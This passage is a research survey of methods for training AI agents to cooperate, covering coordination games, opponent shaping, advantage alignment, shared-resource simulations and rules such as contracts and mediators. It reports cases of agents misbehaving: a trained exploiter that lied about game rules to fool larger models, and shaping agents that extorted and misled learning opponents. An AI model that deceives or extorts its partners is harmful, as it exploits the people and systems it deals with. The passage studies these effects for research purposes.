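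In a test reported in November 2026, 73 people each played one game with agents trained by six methods. Agents trained with Cross-Environment Co-Play had the highest average score, and people rated them the most adaptable. This is impressive because agents from four of the five rival methods had trained in the kitchen used for the test, while the new agents had not. However, the program that generated their training kitchens reused the walls of the five standard kitchens, including both of those used with people, so the new agents had already trained in rooms of the same shape with the equipment in different places.

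### Partners who adapt in turn

An agent that practises only with partners who each stick to one convention learns to follow whichever convention its partner uses. This works well with a partner that won't adapt, but two followers may each wait for the other to begin. A follower also accepts a bad convention even when its partner would have switched to a better one.

Suppose the left lever is now worth 1 point and the right 2, the game lasts 20 rounds, and the partner starts by pulling left. An agent that follows gets 20 points. It could instead pull right for three rounds, scoring nothing, to see whether the partner will switch. If the partner switches, the agent gets 34 points from the other 17 rounds; if not, it goes back to left and gets 17. Trying gives a higher expected score if the chance that the partner will switch is above about 18 per cent.

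Sriraman, Vasilaki and Loftin (2026), in *ConventionPlay*, train agents to make this kind of attempt. Their method has four steps:

1. Train a set of partners by self-play, each of which sticks to one convention.
2. Pair them all with one another, and group those that do well with the same partners.
3. Train a set of followers, each of which practises with only some of the groups and so can follow only some of the conventions.
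4. Train the final agent with both the stubborn partners and the limited followers.

The final agent does not know which kind of partner it has, so it learns to test the partner before settling on a convention. Sriraman and colleagues reported these scores in October 2026, for versions of three tasks in which every convention had a different value:

| Task | Stubborn partner: fictitious co-play | Stubborn partner: ConventionPlay | Limited follower: fictitious co-play | Limited follower: ConventionPlay |
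|---|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing the same action | 37.4 | 36.6 | 24.0 | 52.6 |
| Meeting at a landmark | 56.5 | 60.6 | 53.7 | 66.1 |
| Assembling an object | 38.9 | 44.7 | 14.5 | 53.7 |

The advantage with followers was largest in the assembly task, where agents trained by other methods often got stuck waiting for their partner to commit. Some rival methods did better than fictitious co-play. One, for instance, scored 48.1 with limited followers in the first task. Testing a stubborn partner wastes a few moves, and Sriraman and colleagues put the usual loss at no more than 5 per cent. They did not test the method with people, who might be irritated by a partner that keeps trying to change their plan.

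NestRL, which Biswas and colleagues published in February 2026, also trains agents in levels. Level 0 consists of hand-designed agents that each stick to one recipe. Level 1 agents practise with these and learn to adapt. The final agent, at level 2, practises with frozen level 1 agents. Because level 1 agents usually wait to see what their partner is making, the level 2 agent learns to choose a recipe early and let them follow. It was the first to commit to a recipe in about 80 per cent of games.

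Freezing each level also prevents private conventions, because an agent cannot invent a code with a partner that is no longer learning. Two agents that learned together succeeded every time with each other but only 19 per cent of the time with unfamiliar partners. For agents trained in levels, success rates fell by 5 to 28 percentage points when they changed partners.

In the test with 25 people mentioned earlier, NestRL delivered the dish in 79.6 per cent of games, compared with 52.0 per cent for a rival called PACE, which learns to identify what kind of partner it has. NestRL's success rate also rose over each series of five games, while PACE's stayed flat. When Biswas and colleagues trained PACE in levels too, its success with unfamiliar artificial partners rose from 56 to 83 per cent, and four other designs also improved. Those partners were level 1 agents, which are exactly what training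 in levels prepares an agent to play with. The result with people is better evidence that the method works, though it comes from a small group playing one game.

### Language models

Unlike the agents above, which learn from scratch over millions or billions of moves in a game, a language model starts with a great deal of information about how people work together. But its training may not reward using that information. If people rate one reply at a time, a confident answer to a vague request can score better than a question that would have prevented problems later.

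*CollabLLM* (2025) changes what the training rewards. For each possible reply, software simulates several ways the conversation could continue and scores each whole conversation by how well it serves the user's goal. The reply's reward is the average of these scores:

reward for a reply = average score of the conversations that could follow it

Suppose Ana asks a model to write an advertisement for her van. If it writes one immediately, the simulated conversations that follow might score 5 out of 10 on average, because she has to correct the handover date and the price. If it first asks when she can hand over the van, they might average 8. Training would therefore favour asking first, even though writing the advertisement immediately looks more helpful.

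This is the same idea as rewarding a cook for the number of soups the team delivers, and it has a similar weakness. The quality of the reward depends on how realistic the simulated conversations are, and simulated customers tend to be more polite and forthcoming than real ones. A model trained with them could learn to ask questions that real customers would ignore.

Language models can make the same mistake as self-play agents, even when their prompts explain that they will meet independently developed partners. In *Zero-Shot Coordination among LLM Agents* (November 2026), Hayler, Chirra and colleagues tested models on a game in which Alice sees either a cat or a dog and Bob has to guess which. The pair gain 10 points for a correct guess and lose 10 for a wrong one. Alice can signal without losing points by leaving a light on or off, or give up 5 points to remove a wall so that Bob can see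 the animal. If Bob is equally likely to read the signal either way, signalling earns zero points on average, so she should remove the wall, which guarantees a net gain of 5.

Gemini 3 Pro consistently used the light to mean a cat, but in one game GPT-5.2 took it to mean a dog. Each model's written reasoning described its own reading as the natural one. Two much smaller models, Qwen3-14B and OLMo-3-32B, removed the wall. Newer models did not always do better, since GPT-5.6 Sol removed the wall far less often than GPT-5.2.

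As a remedy, Hayler and colleagues added a principle resembling other-play to each agent's prompt, telling it to avoid any action that relies on a convention it could swap for an equivalent one. Agents then consistently removed the wall. Across nine games, the principle reduced failures in six for Grok 4.1 Fast and in five for GPT-5.2. But it also made agents too cautious, and they kept choosing the safe option in games where they could have worked out a convention as they played.

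The researchers also had software search for a better principle, using programs that Grok 4.1 Fast wrote for two of the games. The resulting principle also helped Grok when it chose its moves directly, and brought modest gains when programs written by different companies' models played together. The gains carried over to some new partners and tasks, but they came from a prompt, which helps most if every developer adopts it. Hayler and colleagues leave training models on such principles to future work. It remains uncertain whether a language model trained for teamwork would keep its gains with unfamiliar partners on unfamiliar tasks.

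### What the training leaves out

Cooperative skill has to work across varied situations, but these methods vary the situation only a little. Even in a billion different kitchens, an agent practises only one task, making soup. The experiments do not show that this practice would make it better at playing Hanabi or sharing a budget.

In most of the games, the agents also can't talk to each other. Two language-model agents facing the levers could talk and agree to pull the left one. Conversation makes the problem easier than it was for earlier agents, but agents that talk can still misunderstand each other, as the programming pairs in CooperBench did. Practice with partners who leave things out or use words differently might reduce these misunderstandings, much as practice with half-trained cooks helped in Overcooked.

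The most serious omission in this research is conflict of interest. In every game described here, both players receive the same reward, and the designers know what it is. Strouse and colleagues acknowledge that their method does not guarantee that an agent will respect its partner's preferences or welfare. Biswas and colleagues leave cases where interests partly conflict to future work.

The habits that agents learn from these methods could work badly when partners' interests differ. Suppose the left lever gives the agent 2 points and its partner 1, the right lever does the reverse, and both get nothing if they choose different levers. An agent that has learned to follow will get only 1 point with any partner that insists on the right lever, while an agent that has learned to steer will get 2 points with a follower but nothing with another agent that insists. An agent trained on the team's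 total score cannot learn when to give way, because the total is 3 for either lever.

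## Training agents whose interests partly conflict

When agents want different things, developers can train each one on its own payoff instead of the team's. In the prisoner's dilemma, agents trained this way learn to defect.

Suppose an agent cooperates with probability *p* and its partner with probability *q*. With the payoffs used earlier (3 for mutual cooperation, 1 for mutual defection, 5 for defecting against a cooperator and 0 for the reverse), the agent's average payoff is:

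V = 3pq + 5(1 − p)q + (1 − p)(1 − q) = 1 + 4q − p − pq

Reinforcement learning moves *p* in whichever direction raises V. The slope of V with respect to *p* is −(1 + *q*), which is negative whatever the partner does, so every step makes the agent less cooperative. The slope is steepest when the partner always cooperates. Two agents that both start at one half average 2.25 points each at first, and 1 point each by the end of training.

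The slope with respect to *q* is 4 − *p*, so the agent can gain far more from a change in its partner's behaviour than from a change in its own. Ordinary training does not use this, because it treats the partner as a fixed part of the world.

### When repetition makes cooperation pay

Repeating the game helps only if the partner's later moves depend on the agent's earlier ones. Suppose again that the partner cooperates until the agent defects and then defects in every round after that, and that a point in the next round is worth γ times as much as a point now. Cooperating throughout is worth 3 + 3γ + 3γ² + …, or 3/(1 − γ). Defecting is worth 5 now and 1 in every later round, or 5 + γ/(1 − γ). Cooperating is at least as good as defecting when γ is 0.5 or more.

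An agent can learn to cooperate in these settings only from a partner that punishes defection. Untrained agents move more or less at random, regardless of the last round, so defecting against them earns more in every round. Both agents therefore usually learn to defect before either has learned to retaliate. In *Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness*, Foerster, Chen and colleagues (2017) trained pairs of simple agents on a repeated prisoner's dilemma that gave each agent −1 for mutual cooperation and −2 for mutual defection. Ordinary learners averaged −1.98, close to the score for constant mutual defection.

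Language models start out more cooperative, but the same kind of training removes this tendency. In *Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models*, Piche, Muqeeth and colleagues (2025) had small models from the Qwen, Llama and Gemma families play ten-round prisoner's dilemmas. They renamed the moves A and B to make the game harder to recognise. All the models sometimes cooperated at first, but drifted into defection as they trained on their own payoffs.

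### Learning that the partner is learning

Foerster and colleagues' remedy, LOLA, takes account of how the partner will learn. It has three steps:

1. Predict the partner's next learning step, assuming that the partner is an ordinary learner.
2. Work out what the agent's own payoff would be after that step.
3. Change the agent's behaviour in the direction that raises this later payoff.

The resulting update for agent 1 is:

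θ₁ ← θ₁ + δ∇₁V₁ + δη(∇₂V₁)ᵀ∇₁∇₂V₂

Here θ₁ and θ₂ are the numbers that determine each agent's behaviour, and V₁ and V₂ are the agents' expected total payoffs. ∇₁ and ∇₂ are the slopes with respect to θ₁ and θ₂. δ is agent 1's step size, and η is the step size it expects from agent 2. The raised T means that the two slopes are multiplied as lists of numbers.

An ordinary learner uses only the first two terms. In the last term, ∇₂V₁ measures how much agent 1 gains when its partner's behaviour changes, and ∇₁∇₂V₂ measures how agent 1's behaviour changes the direction in which its partner will learn.

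In the one-off game, LOLA's extra term pushes the agent towards defection even faster than ordinary training does. The more the agent cooperates, the stronger its partner's incentive to defect, so cooperating teaches the partner to defect.

In the repeated game, agent 1 can reward its partner for cooperating. Suppose agent 1 always defects after its partner defects, and cooperates with probability *r* after its partner cooperates. The partner cooperates with probability *q* in every round. Over many rounds, the partner's average payoff changes with *q* at the rate *r*(4 − 2*q*) − 1. If *q* is 0.5 and *r* is 0.2, the rate is −0.4, so the partner learns to cooperate less. If *r* is instead 0.5, the rate is 0.5, so the partner learns to cooperate more.

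An ordinary learner in agent 1's place would lower *r*. When *r* and *q* are both one half, raising *r* lowers its score at a rate of 0.75 points per round. The LOLA term adds 9η, where η is the step size the agent expects its partner to use, so a LOLA agent will raise *r* if η is larger than about 0.08. It learns to reciprocate because doing so teaches its partner to cooperate.

Pairs of LOLA agents averaged −1.06 in the experiment, close to full cooperation. They played tit for tat with 81 per cent probability, compared with 21 per cent for ordinary learners. Adopting LOLA was also in each agent's own interest. In a separate comparison, switching to it raised an agent's score from −1.99 to −1.28 with an ordinary learner as partner, and from −1.54 to −1.04 with a LOLA partner. An agent built to exploit LOLA by predicting its learning steps gained no advantage, scoring −1.17 to LOLA's −1.14.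 Foerster and colleagues had not tried other kinds of exploiter but expected that some might work.

They also tested LOLA in the Coin Game, where a red agent and a blue agent each gain 1 point for any coin they take, but an agent loses 2 points when the other takes a coin of its colour. Ordinary learners took every coin they could. About 80 per cent of the coins that LOLA agents took were their own colour. These agents could read their partner's parameters, which a rival company would be unlikely to share. When the agents had to estimate the parameters from their partner's play, the figure fell to about 60 per cent.

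Another problem is that when both agents use LOLA, each wrongly assumes that the other is an ordinary learner. *COLA* (2022) describes the result as "arrogant" behaviour, in which each agent expects to shape the other without adapting in return. *Stable Opponent Shaping in Differentiable Games* (2018) traces LOLA's failures to agents that press ahead because they expect their partner to respond. According to Piche and colleagues, LOLA's computation also grows with the square of the number of parameters in the model, which rules it out for language models with billions of them.

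### Advantage alignment

Duque, Aghajohari and colleagues (2024), in *Advantage Alignment Algorithms*, found a much cheaper way to a similar result. It uses a quantity that many training methods already compute, the advantage of a move, which is how much better the move turned out than the agent's average from the same position. Ordinary training makes a move more likely if its advantage is positive. Advantage alignment adds a term:

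credit for a move = A₁ + βγ × S × A₂

A₁ is the move's advantage for the agent, and A₂ is its partner's advantage in the same round. S is the sum of the agent's own advantages in earlier rounds, with recent rounds counting for more, and β sets the strength of the new term. The sign of the new term depends on how the game has gone so far:

| | Round goes well for the partner | Round goes badly for the partner |
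|---|---|---|
| Earlier rounds went well for the agent | Makes the agent's move more likely | Makes it less likely |
| Earlier rounds went badly for the agent | Makes it less likely | Makes it more likely |

Suppose β is 1, γ is 0.9, and cooperating now has an advantage of −1 for the agent and 3 for its partner. If the only earlier round went 2 points better than average for the agent, the credit is −1 + 0.9 × (0.9 × 2) × 3 = 3.86, and training favours cooperating. If that round went 2 points worse than average, the credit is −5.86, and training favours defecting. The agent learns something close to tit for tat without being programmed to copy its partner.

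Duque and colleagues proved that, under certain technical assumptions, LOLA's extra term has a similar form. They also proved that the new term vanishes at any Nash equilibrium. They present this as a strength, but constant mutual defection is also a Nash equilibrium, so the method cannot move two agents out of it once they have settled there.

Advantage alignment was tested in a Melting Pot world where seven agents pick apples from bushes that stop growing back if the agents strip them. Five of the agents were copies of the trained agent and two were exploiters. Advantage alignment scored 1.63 on a scale where 0 is the score of an agent that acts at random and 1 is the score of an agent trained to exploit others. None of the other methods averaged more than 0.94. The 1.63 comes from the best of ten training runs, so a typical run would probably score lower.

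### Language models that reciprocate

Piche and colleagues adapted advantage alignment to a language model, Qwen-2.5-7B. In the prisoner's dilemma, pairs of the trained agents averaged 2.96 points per round, out of a possible 3. With β set to zero and everything else unchanged, they averaged 1.

A harder game, Trust-and-Split, requires the agents to talk. In each of ten rounds, two agents divide ten coins. Each has a secret hand of rock, paper or scissors, and the agent with the winning hand values each coin at 10 while the other values it at 1. Each agent sends the other one message and then states how many coins it wants. If the requests total more than ten, the software divides the coins in proportion to them. The hands and requests then become public.

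The agents do best if they tell the truth and the winner takes everything, which earns each of them 50 per round on average. The researchers compared agents trained with advantage alignment with greedy agents, trained on their own payoff, and generous ones, trained on the total:

| Agent | Score with a copy | Score against a greedy agent | Greedy agent's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy | 27.5 | 27.5 | 27.5 |
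| Generous | 49.9 | 17.5 | 50.6 |
| Advantage alignment | 41.6 | 26.2 | 30.0 |

A greedy partner scores 30.0 with the advantage-alignment agent, compared with 37.1 for a generous one. In a similar game without messages, where agents divided hats, books and balls, pairs trained with advantage alignment achieved about 86 per cent of the possible total.

The researchers then trained new agents to exploit one fixed partner each. The agent trained against the advantage-alignment agent learned to cooperate. The one trained against OpenAI's much larger GPT-OSS-120B learned in only about 50 training steps to cheat by lying about the rules. When it held scissors against rock, for example, it claimed that scissors beat rock and that it should therefore get the coins, and GPT-OSS-120B accepted this. A single run against GPT-5 nano had the same result. Both were 2025 models set to reason only briefly,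 and a current model that checked the rules would probably not be fooled. But the exploiter could then look for a subtler trick, so any fixed model that others can practise against may be at risk.

The method is also unreliable. In Trust-and-Split, two of the eight training runs ended in greedy play. Without those two, the pairs averaged about 46 of the possible 50. When the same settings were used with another model, Olmo3 7B, all three runs broke down and the model began to produce malformed text. The copies in the table came from the same training run, so the score of 41.6 does not show how well two separately trained agents would perform together.

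This training requires a number for the partner's payoff, as do the formulas for building in concern for others. That number is hard to get outside a designed game, but the agent doesn't need it once training is finished.

### Varied partners in place of a theory of learning

In *Multi-agent cooperation through learning-aware policy gradients*, Meulemans, Kobayashi and colleagues (2024) trained an agent without building in any assumption about how its partner learns. The agent played many games in a row with a partner that updated itself after each one, and the agent could remember all the games, so it learned how its moves affected the partner's later behaviour. But the researchers still had to divide the agents into fast learners and slow learners that observed the fast ones.

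Weis, Wołczyk and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference*, removed this division. They trained small networks on a 100-round prisoner's dilemma, using ordinary reinforcement learning on each agent's own payoff. Each agent played half its games against another learning agent and half against fixed strategies drawn at random. Each fixed strategy had its own probability of cooperating after each possible outcome of the last round. The agent had to work out which kind of partner it had from the partner's moves. The trained agents ended up cooperating with each other.

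Practice with varied partners helps players who want the same outcome by discouraging private conventions, but here it works through extortion. In the earlier example, suppose agent 1 settles on an *r* of 0.6. A partner that always defects gets 1 point per round, and one that always cooperates gets 1.8, so a partner that adapts will learn to cooperate. Agent 1 then gets 3.8, having given up just enough to keep its partner cooperating.

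Weis and colleagues reproduced the process one stage at a time:

1. An agent trained only against the fixed strategies learned to identify its partner's strategy during a game and switch to the best response.
2. The researchers froze this agent and trained a new one against it. The new agent learned to extort it, because an agent that adapts to its partner can be led.
3. They trained two extorters against each other. Each one's pressure made the other more cooperative, first within a game and then permanently.

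Two further tests support this account. Agents that trained only with another learner ended up defecting. So did agents that trained with the full mix of learners and fixed strategies but were told which partner they had. An agent with that information has no need to adapt during the game, so its partner cannot influence how it adapts.

This might explain why Piche and colleagues' language models defected without the advantage-alignment term even when they trained against older versions of themselves. Those versions may have been too alike for the model to learn to adapt to its opponent. Weis and colleagues suggest that their method should suit language models, which already adapt to what they read during a conversation, but they have not tested it on one. Their evidence comes from a single game, and with one of their two learning algorithms, some pairs of extorters began cooperating but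 later returned to defecting.

### Shaping as extortion

Extortion turned into cooperation in these experiments because both agents could extort each other. Garcia Segura, Hailes and Musolesi (2025), in *Opponent Shaping in LLM Agents*, tested what happens when only one can. They used two copies of a small language model, Gemma 2 2B. The opponent learned after each 20-round game. The "shaper" saw a running count of past outcomes and learned only after five games, from its total score. Training therefore rewarded the shaper for moves that changed the opponent's later behaviour.

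| Game | Two ordinary learners | Shaper | Shaper's opponent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma | 1.00 each | 3.96 | 0.10 |
| Chicken | 2.00 each | 2.98 | 1.01 |
| Stag hunt | 1.30 each | 3.96 | 3.96 |

In the prisoner's dilemma, the opponent finished with less than the 1 point it could have secured by always defecting. Ordinary extortion leaves the victim slightly better off for complying, so this opponent was misled as well as extorted. The shaper began by cooperating often, then cooperated less in stages while the opponent went on cooperating. It succeeded about equally well whether the opponent initially cooperated 25, 50 or 75 per cent of the time.

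In the stag hunt, where ordinary learners ended up hunting hare in 90 per cent of runs, the same method led both players to hunt stag every time. It also produced mutual cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma when the researchers raised the shaper's reward for that outcome. When they instead rewarded the shaper for the two players' total, the shaper ended up cooperating while its opponent defected. Whether the partner gained from the same ability to influence its learning therefore depended on the game and on what the shaper was rewarded for.

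A language model that stays fixed after release is safe from this attack, though it can still adapt to its partner within a conversation. A company that retrains its agent on records of past deals is at greater risk. If a car dealer's agent made concessions only when Ana's agent opened with a low price, retraining on those sales would teach Ana's agent to open with a low price with everyone.

Refusing to adapt would protect an agent, but it would also remove what led Weis and colleagues' agents to cooperate. A better defence may be to let both agents shape each other. The Cooperative AI Foundation has asked for research on how differences in agents' capabilities affect cooperation, and these experiments suggest that these differences matter a great deal. An agent from a well-funded laboratory could extort a cheaper one in a market where two equally able agents would cooperate.

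### Rewarding the cooperative choice itself

Developers can also directly reward the behaviour they want. In *Moral Alignment for LLM Agents*, Tennant, Hailes and Musolesi (2024) trained Gemma 2 2B on the repeated prisoner's dilemma with moral rewards. A utilitarian reward counted both players' payoffs, and a deontological (duty-based) reward penalised the agent for defecting against a partner that had just cooperated. Moral training could undo a selfish strategy the model had learned earlier, and some of the moral strategies carried over to other small games.

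The two rewards differ in how much they expose an agent to exploitation. The utilitarian reward gives the partner's payoff full weight, so the agent keeps cooperating even with a defector. Piche and colleagues' generous agents had the same kind of reward, and greedy partners took nearly three times as much as they did. The deontological penalty allows the agent to retaliate but gives it no incentive to. *When Ethics and Payoffs Diverge* (2025) notes that ethical constraints have encouraged cooperation in earlier studies, but may also make models easier to exploit.

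Moral rewards mainly change an agent's disposition, which developers can set directly. In *Aligning Large Language Model Agents with Rational and Moral Preferences* (2025), researchers calculated the best choices for a self-interested player and for a morally motivated one, then trained GPT-4o to copy one set or the other. Neither version needed to become better at finding mutual gains.

In the prisoner's dilemma, learning-aware training may do little more than moral training to raise skill. When Piche and colleagues told a Qwen model without this training to play tit for tat, it did so. The model already had the ability, so training added the inclination to use it. But in the two games about dividing items, similar instructions failed to produce robust cooperation, even though they spelled out which items to give up and when to retaliate. Training therefore seems to have added some ability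 in those games, at least for a model of this size. A stronger model might have managed with the instructions alone.

### From small games to negotiation and shared work

There is little evidence that any of these gains carry over to harder problems. Piche and colleagues trained separate agents for each game and did not test whether an agent trained on one could play another. Tennant and colleagues did test their model on other games, but *MoralReason* (2025) argues that these were too similar to the training game to prove that the model had learned anything general.

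Training models directly on negotiation works by one measure, how much of the gains they capture. *Instructing LLMs to Negotiate using Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) describes a model with 30 billion parameters that learned to bargain by being rewarded for the money it made. It captured more than twice as much of the gains as larger models did, including GPT-5.4 at a high reasoning setting, and still performed well against unfamiliar and hostile opponents. But an agent can capture more of the gains without increasing the total, as Ana's agent would by pressing Ben for a larger share of the same $800. The result is encouraging because it shows that bargaining ability can carry over to new opponents, but the model may have learned mostly how to take a larger share.

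The final result of a game can also be too crude a signal to learn from. *Playing social deduction games with reinforcement fine-tuned large language models* (2026) trained models on games in which players have secret roles and must work out who is on their side. Rewarding only wins and losses did not reliably teach them to do so. The models improved further when training also rewarded them for reading other players correctly and for influencing them. Rewarding influence has the same weakness as shaping, because influence is also useful to a manipulator.

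Reciprocity may be especially hard to transfer because it depends on seeing what the partner did. In the prisoner's dilemma, players see a defection at once. In Trust-and-Split, the software reveals both hands after every round, so a liar can expect punishment in the next round. But Ana's agent never learns what the van was worth to Ben, and if the two never deal again, it could not punish a lie even if it discovered one. Agents that share a computing budget see which jobs the others run, but they may not know whether a partner exaggerated a job's importance or misjudged it.

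Researchers could test how much this matters by hiding the hands after some or all rounds of Trust-and-Split and retraining the agents. They could then pair the resulting agents with partners from other developers, without further practice, in a negotiation like the van sale and a shared task like MAMUBench's overnight computing jobs. Researchers would need to see the partners' scores rise as well as the agents' own, because an agent could also raise its own score through extortion.

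## Rules and mediators as an alternative to training

An alternative to training agents one model at a time is to change the rules they act under, which is how people solve many cooperation problems. A shopper can buy from a stranger online while knowing very little about the seller's character, because other buyers have left reviews, the payment company can return her money and a court can order the seller to pay. In *When AIs Become Unruly Swarms* (2026), Bariach and Law argue that building well-behaved models one at a time is not enough, because safety will depend on the world that AI agents share.

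The best argument for rules is that they work on agents whose developers never tried to make them cooperative. A large enough fine gives even a completely selfish agent a reason to cooperate. Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues (2026) point out in *CoopEval* that training helps only if the people who build or use an agent choose it. Further training on the agent's own payoff may also undo the cooperation it learned, whereas an owner has no reason to train away cooperation that a rule has made profitable.

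But agents still need some of the skill that rules were supposed to replace. They have to understand a rule before they can respond sensibly to it. Where nobody is in charge, they also have to choose the rule themselves, and if nobody enforces it, they have to follow it voluntarily.

### A shared lake

GovSim, an early test of language-model agents, gave them a problem without any rules for solving it. Piatti, Jin and colleagues (2024), in *Cooperate or Collapse*, put five agents around a lake that holds up to 100 tons of fish. Each month has three steps:

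1. Each agent privately decides how much to catch.
2. The software reveals every catch, and the agents talk.
3. The remaining fish double, up to the limit of 100 tons. If the stock falls below 5 tons, the lake never recovers.

The group can take 50 tons a month indefinitely, which gives each agent 10 tons a month and 120 over a year. If each takes 12 instead, 40 tons are left after the first month and grow to 80. After a second month at the same rate, 20 tons are left and grow to 40. The agents take all of that in the third month, so each ends up with a total of 32 tons.

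Two other versions of the test replace the fish with grazing land and clean river water. Groups of GPT-4o agents kept the resource going for 12 months in 8 of 15 runs, Claude 3 Opus groups in 7 and GPT-4-turbo groups in 6. Most of the 15 models tested never did. When a newcomer told to maximise its own profit joined an established GPT-4o group, successful runs fell from 8 to 5. In one of those 5, the other agents talked the newcomer into taking less.

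These agents could hold one another to an agreement only by talking, and talking reduced overuse by 21 per cent. Groups also lasted longer when their models were better at working out what other agents believed (a correlation of 0.83). This supports the view that rules depend on skill, though these models may simply have been more capable overall.

Another result favours rules. Groups lasted much longer when a prompt told agents to consider what would happen if everyone acted the same way. According to *Reproducibility Study of "Cooperate or Collapse"* (2025), the prompt stated the sustainable catch, already calculated, and warned that the resource would shrink if everyone took more. The prompt was therefore much like a posted catch limit, and it helped although nobody enforced it.

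These models are all from 2024 or earlier, and current ones would do the arithmetic easily. Researchers have since studied elected leaders, sanctions and reputation among agents, and *Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?* (2026) examines whether agents can change their own rules as the resource runs out. Giving agents the power to punish does not always help, since some o3-mini agents overused it in the public goods game described earlier.

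### Four ways to make cooperation pay

*CoopEval* compares four kinds of rule on the same models. Under repetition, the same players have an 80 per cent chance of meeting again after each round. Under reputation, each player meets a new partner every round and sees a record of that partner's recent moves. The other two, mediation and contracts, can both solve the one-off prisoner's dilemma.

A mediator here is a program that moves for any player who delegates to it. It might cooperate if both players delegate, and defect for a player who delegates alone. With the payoffs used earlier, if the other player delegates, delegating earns 3 and staying out earns at most 1. If the other player stays out and defects, delegating earns 1, the same as defecting. Delegating is therefore never worse than staying out. This has the same effect as Tennenholtz's matching programs, but neither player has to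 reveal any code.

A contract changes the payoffs by moving points between the players. Suppose both agree that anyone who defects against a cooperator must give the cooperator 2.5 points. Defecting against a cooperator then earns 2.5 instead of 5, which is less than the 3 for cooperating. Cooperating against a defector earns 2.5 instead of 0, which is more than the 1 for defecting. Each player now does better by cooperating, whatever the other does.

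In *CoopEval*, the agents designed these mediators and contracts themselves. Each agent proposed one, voted for every proposal it approved of, and then played under the winner. The games were the prisoner's dilemma, a three-player public goods game, a trust game and the traveller's dilemma. In the trust game, one player decides whether to invest and the other decides whether to share the returns. In the traveller's dilemma, two players each name a price from $2 to $5. Both receive the lower price, but the player who named it gains an extra $2 and the other loses $2, so each has a reason to undercut the other until both name $2.

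Tewolde and colleagues proved that all four rules can support full cooperation among rational players, provided that repeated games are likely enough to continue. Mutual defection remains possible under each of them, so the proof doesn't show what real agents will do. The experiment tested Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2, GPT-4o, Qwen3-30B and two versions of Gemini 3 Flash, one of which reasoned before answering. In the table, 0 is the payoff when everyone defects and 1 is the payoff when everyone cooperates:

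| Rule | Average payoff, all six models | Average after the best-scoring models spread |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.07 | 0.02 |
| Reputation, including the records of past partners | 0.23 | – |
| Reputation, partner's own record only | 0.32 | – |
| Repetition | 0.59 | 0.99 |
| Mediation | 0.70 | 1.00 |
| Contracts | 0.80 | 1.00 |

The last column comes from a simulation of owners switching to whichever model earns more. Over 1,000 steps, models that score above average become more common and the others rarer. This removes the few cooperators when there is no rule, and the agents that fail to use the rule when there is one.

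The rise from 0.07 to 0.80 is strong evidence for rules because it came without retraining any model. The starting point was low partly because the researchers told every agent to maximise its own points, but that instruction also makes the test harder and more useful. An important limit is that the simulation could choose only among six existing models. Nobody trained an agent to look for loopholes in the contracts, and Tewolde and colleagues leave purpose-built agents to future work.

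### The skill that rules still need

The same experiment also supports the view that the models' own skill matters. All four rules could have produced full cooperation, so the differences in how much cooperation they produced came from how well the models used them.

Reputation did worst because the agents hardly rewarded good behaviour. They cooperated less with partners who had cooperated in the last round than with partners who had no record. Giving them more information about whom a partner had dealt with made the results worse, although in theory this information helps an agent tell an unprovoked defection from a justified punishment. Today's agents might therefore benefit much less than people do from a market that has only a review system.

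GPT-4o and Qwen3-30B often failed to delegate to a mediator even when it was in their interest. Under the same mediation rule, GPT-4o scored 0.24 and the Gemini version that reasoned scored 0.87. GPT-4o sometimes recognised that one choice was always better and then picked at random to "stay unpredictable". Contracts were also too complicated for the weaker models in the stag hunt, a game that two players can solve just by talking.

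The agents were fairly good at writing rules. Depending on the game, 70 to 90 per cent of votes usually had at least one proposal that every player approved. The trust game was hardest, and for most models only half to two thirds of the proposed contracts would have led selfish players to cooperate. But a group can tolerate some bad proposals if its members can recognise the better contract. If two agents each write a sound contract 60 per cent of the time and their mistakes are independent, at least one of them will do so 84 per cent of the time.

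Contracts also shift the conflict to who gets the gains. Under contracts, the Gemini version that didn't reason averaged 1.14, more than it would have earned if everyone had cooperated, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 averaged 0.56. Tewolde and colleagues describe Claude as sometimes overly nice. When an agent cooperates by signing a bad contract, its owner gains little.

The software carried out every contract, so the study did not test whether agents would keep an agreement. In GovSim, where nothing enforced agreements, one selfish newcomer was enough to ruin some groups.

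### Rules inside one company

A company that runs a whole team of agents can impose rules on it. In December 2026, Andrew Hall and four colleagues published Anthropic's *The political economy of multi-agent governance*, which considers five ways in which agents that each act sensibly can produce bad results together. Anthropic had seen four of them in its own teams, which range from a few agents to thousands.

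Groups of agents can fail through the tragedy of the commons, free riding (where agents leave the work to others), failure to coordinate, and information cascades, in which agents copy earlier agents instead of using their own evidence. Suppose each agent's evidence is independently right 70 per cent of the time. The first two agents will both be wrong 9 per cent of the time, and a third agent that sees them agree has good reason to follow them even against its own evidence, as does every agent after it. A rule that every agent must record its own judgement before seeing the others' would prevent this, whatever the agents' skill.

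The last failure, rule proliferation, is a risk of using rules as the remedy. Each new rule may make sense when an agent adds it, but a team can end up with so many that they hinder its work.

Hall and colleagues recreated the failures under controlled conditions and tried remedies from political economy, the study of how societies govern themselves. They are optimistic about fixing some of the problems, at least in the short run, but describe their results as only an early hint of which remedies carry over to AI. Success would also be easier inside Anthropic, where all the agents have the same owner, than in a market.

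### AI as a mediator between people

A mediator can help even without the power to act for the parties, as in Schelling's problem of the lost money. The Habermas Machine, which Dafoe gave as an example of AI helping people coordinate, has the same role in political discussions.

Tessler, Bakker and colleagues (2024), in *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation*, tested an AI mediator trained to write statements that whole groups would approve. The test involved 5,734 people in the United Kingdom. Participants first wrote down their opinions on a subject such as immigration or universal childcare (Harvard T.H. Chan School of Public Health, *Using AI can help groups find common ground on polarizing topics*). The model drafted several statements for the group, and the participants ranked and criticised them. The model then revised the statements, and the group chose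 a winner from the new versions.

Participants preferred the AI mediator's statements to those of human mediators, and rated them clearer, more informative and less biased. Groups were also less divided afterwards, which did not happen when people only shared their opinions. This suggests that the drafting helped, not just reading what others thought.

The experiment is much weaker evidence about bargaining, because participants had little reason to hide their opinions and gave up nothing by approving a statement. Ana and Ben would each gain by exaggerating, and Myerson and Satterthwaite's limit applies to any mediator that must rely on what the parties report. A third agent that two rival AI systems built and checked together would be more powerful, because it could decide for them. Training a mediator to please the group also gives it no reason to consider anyone else.

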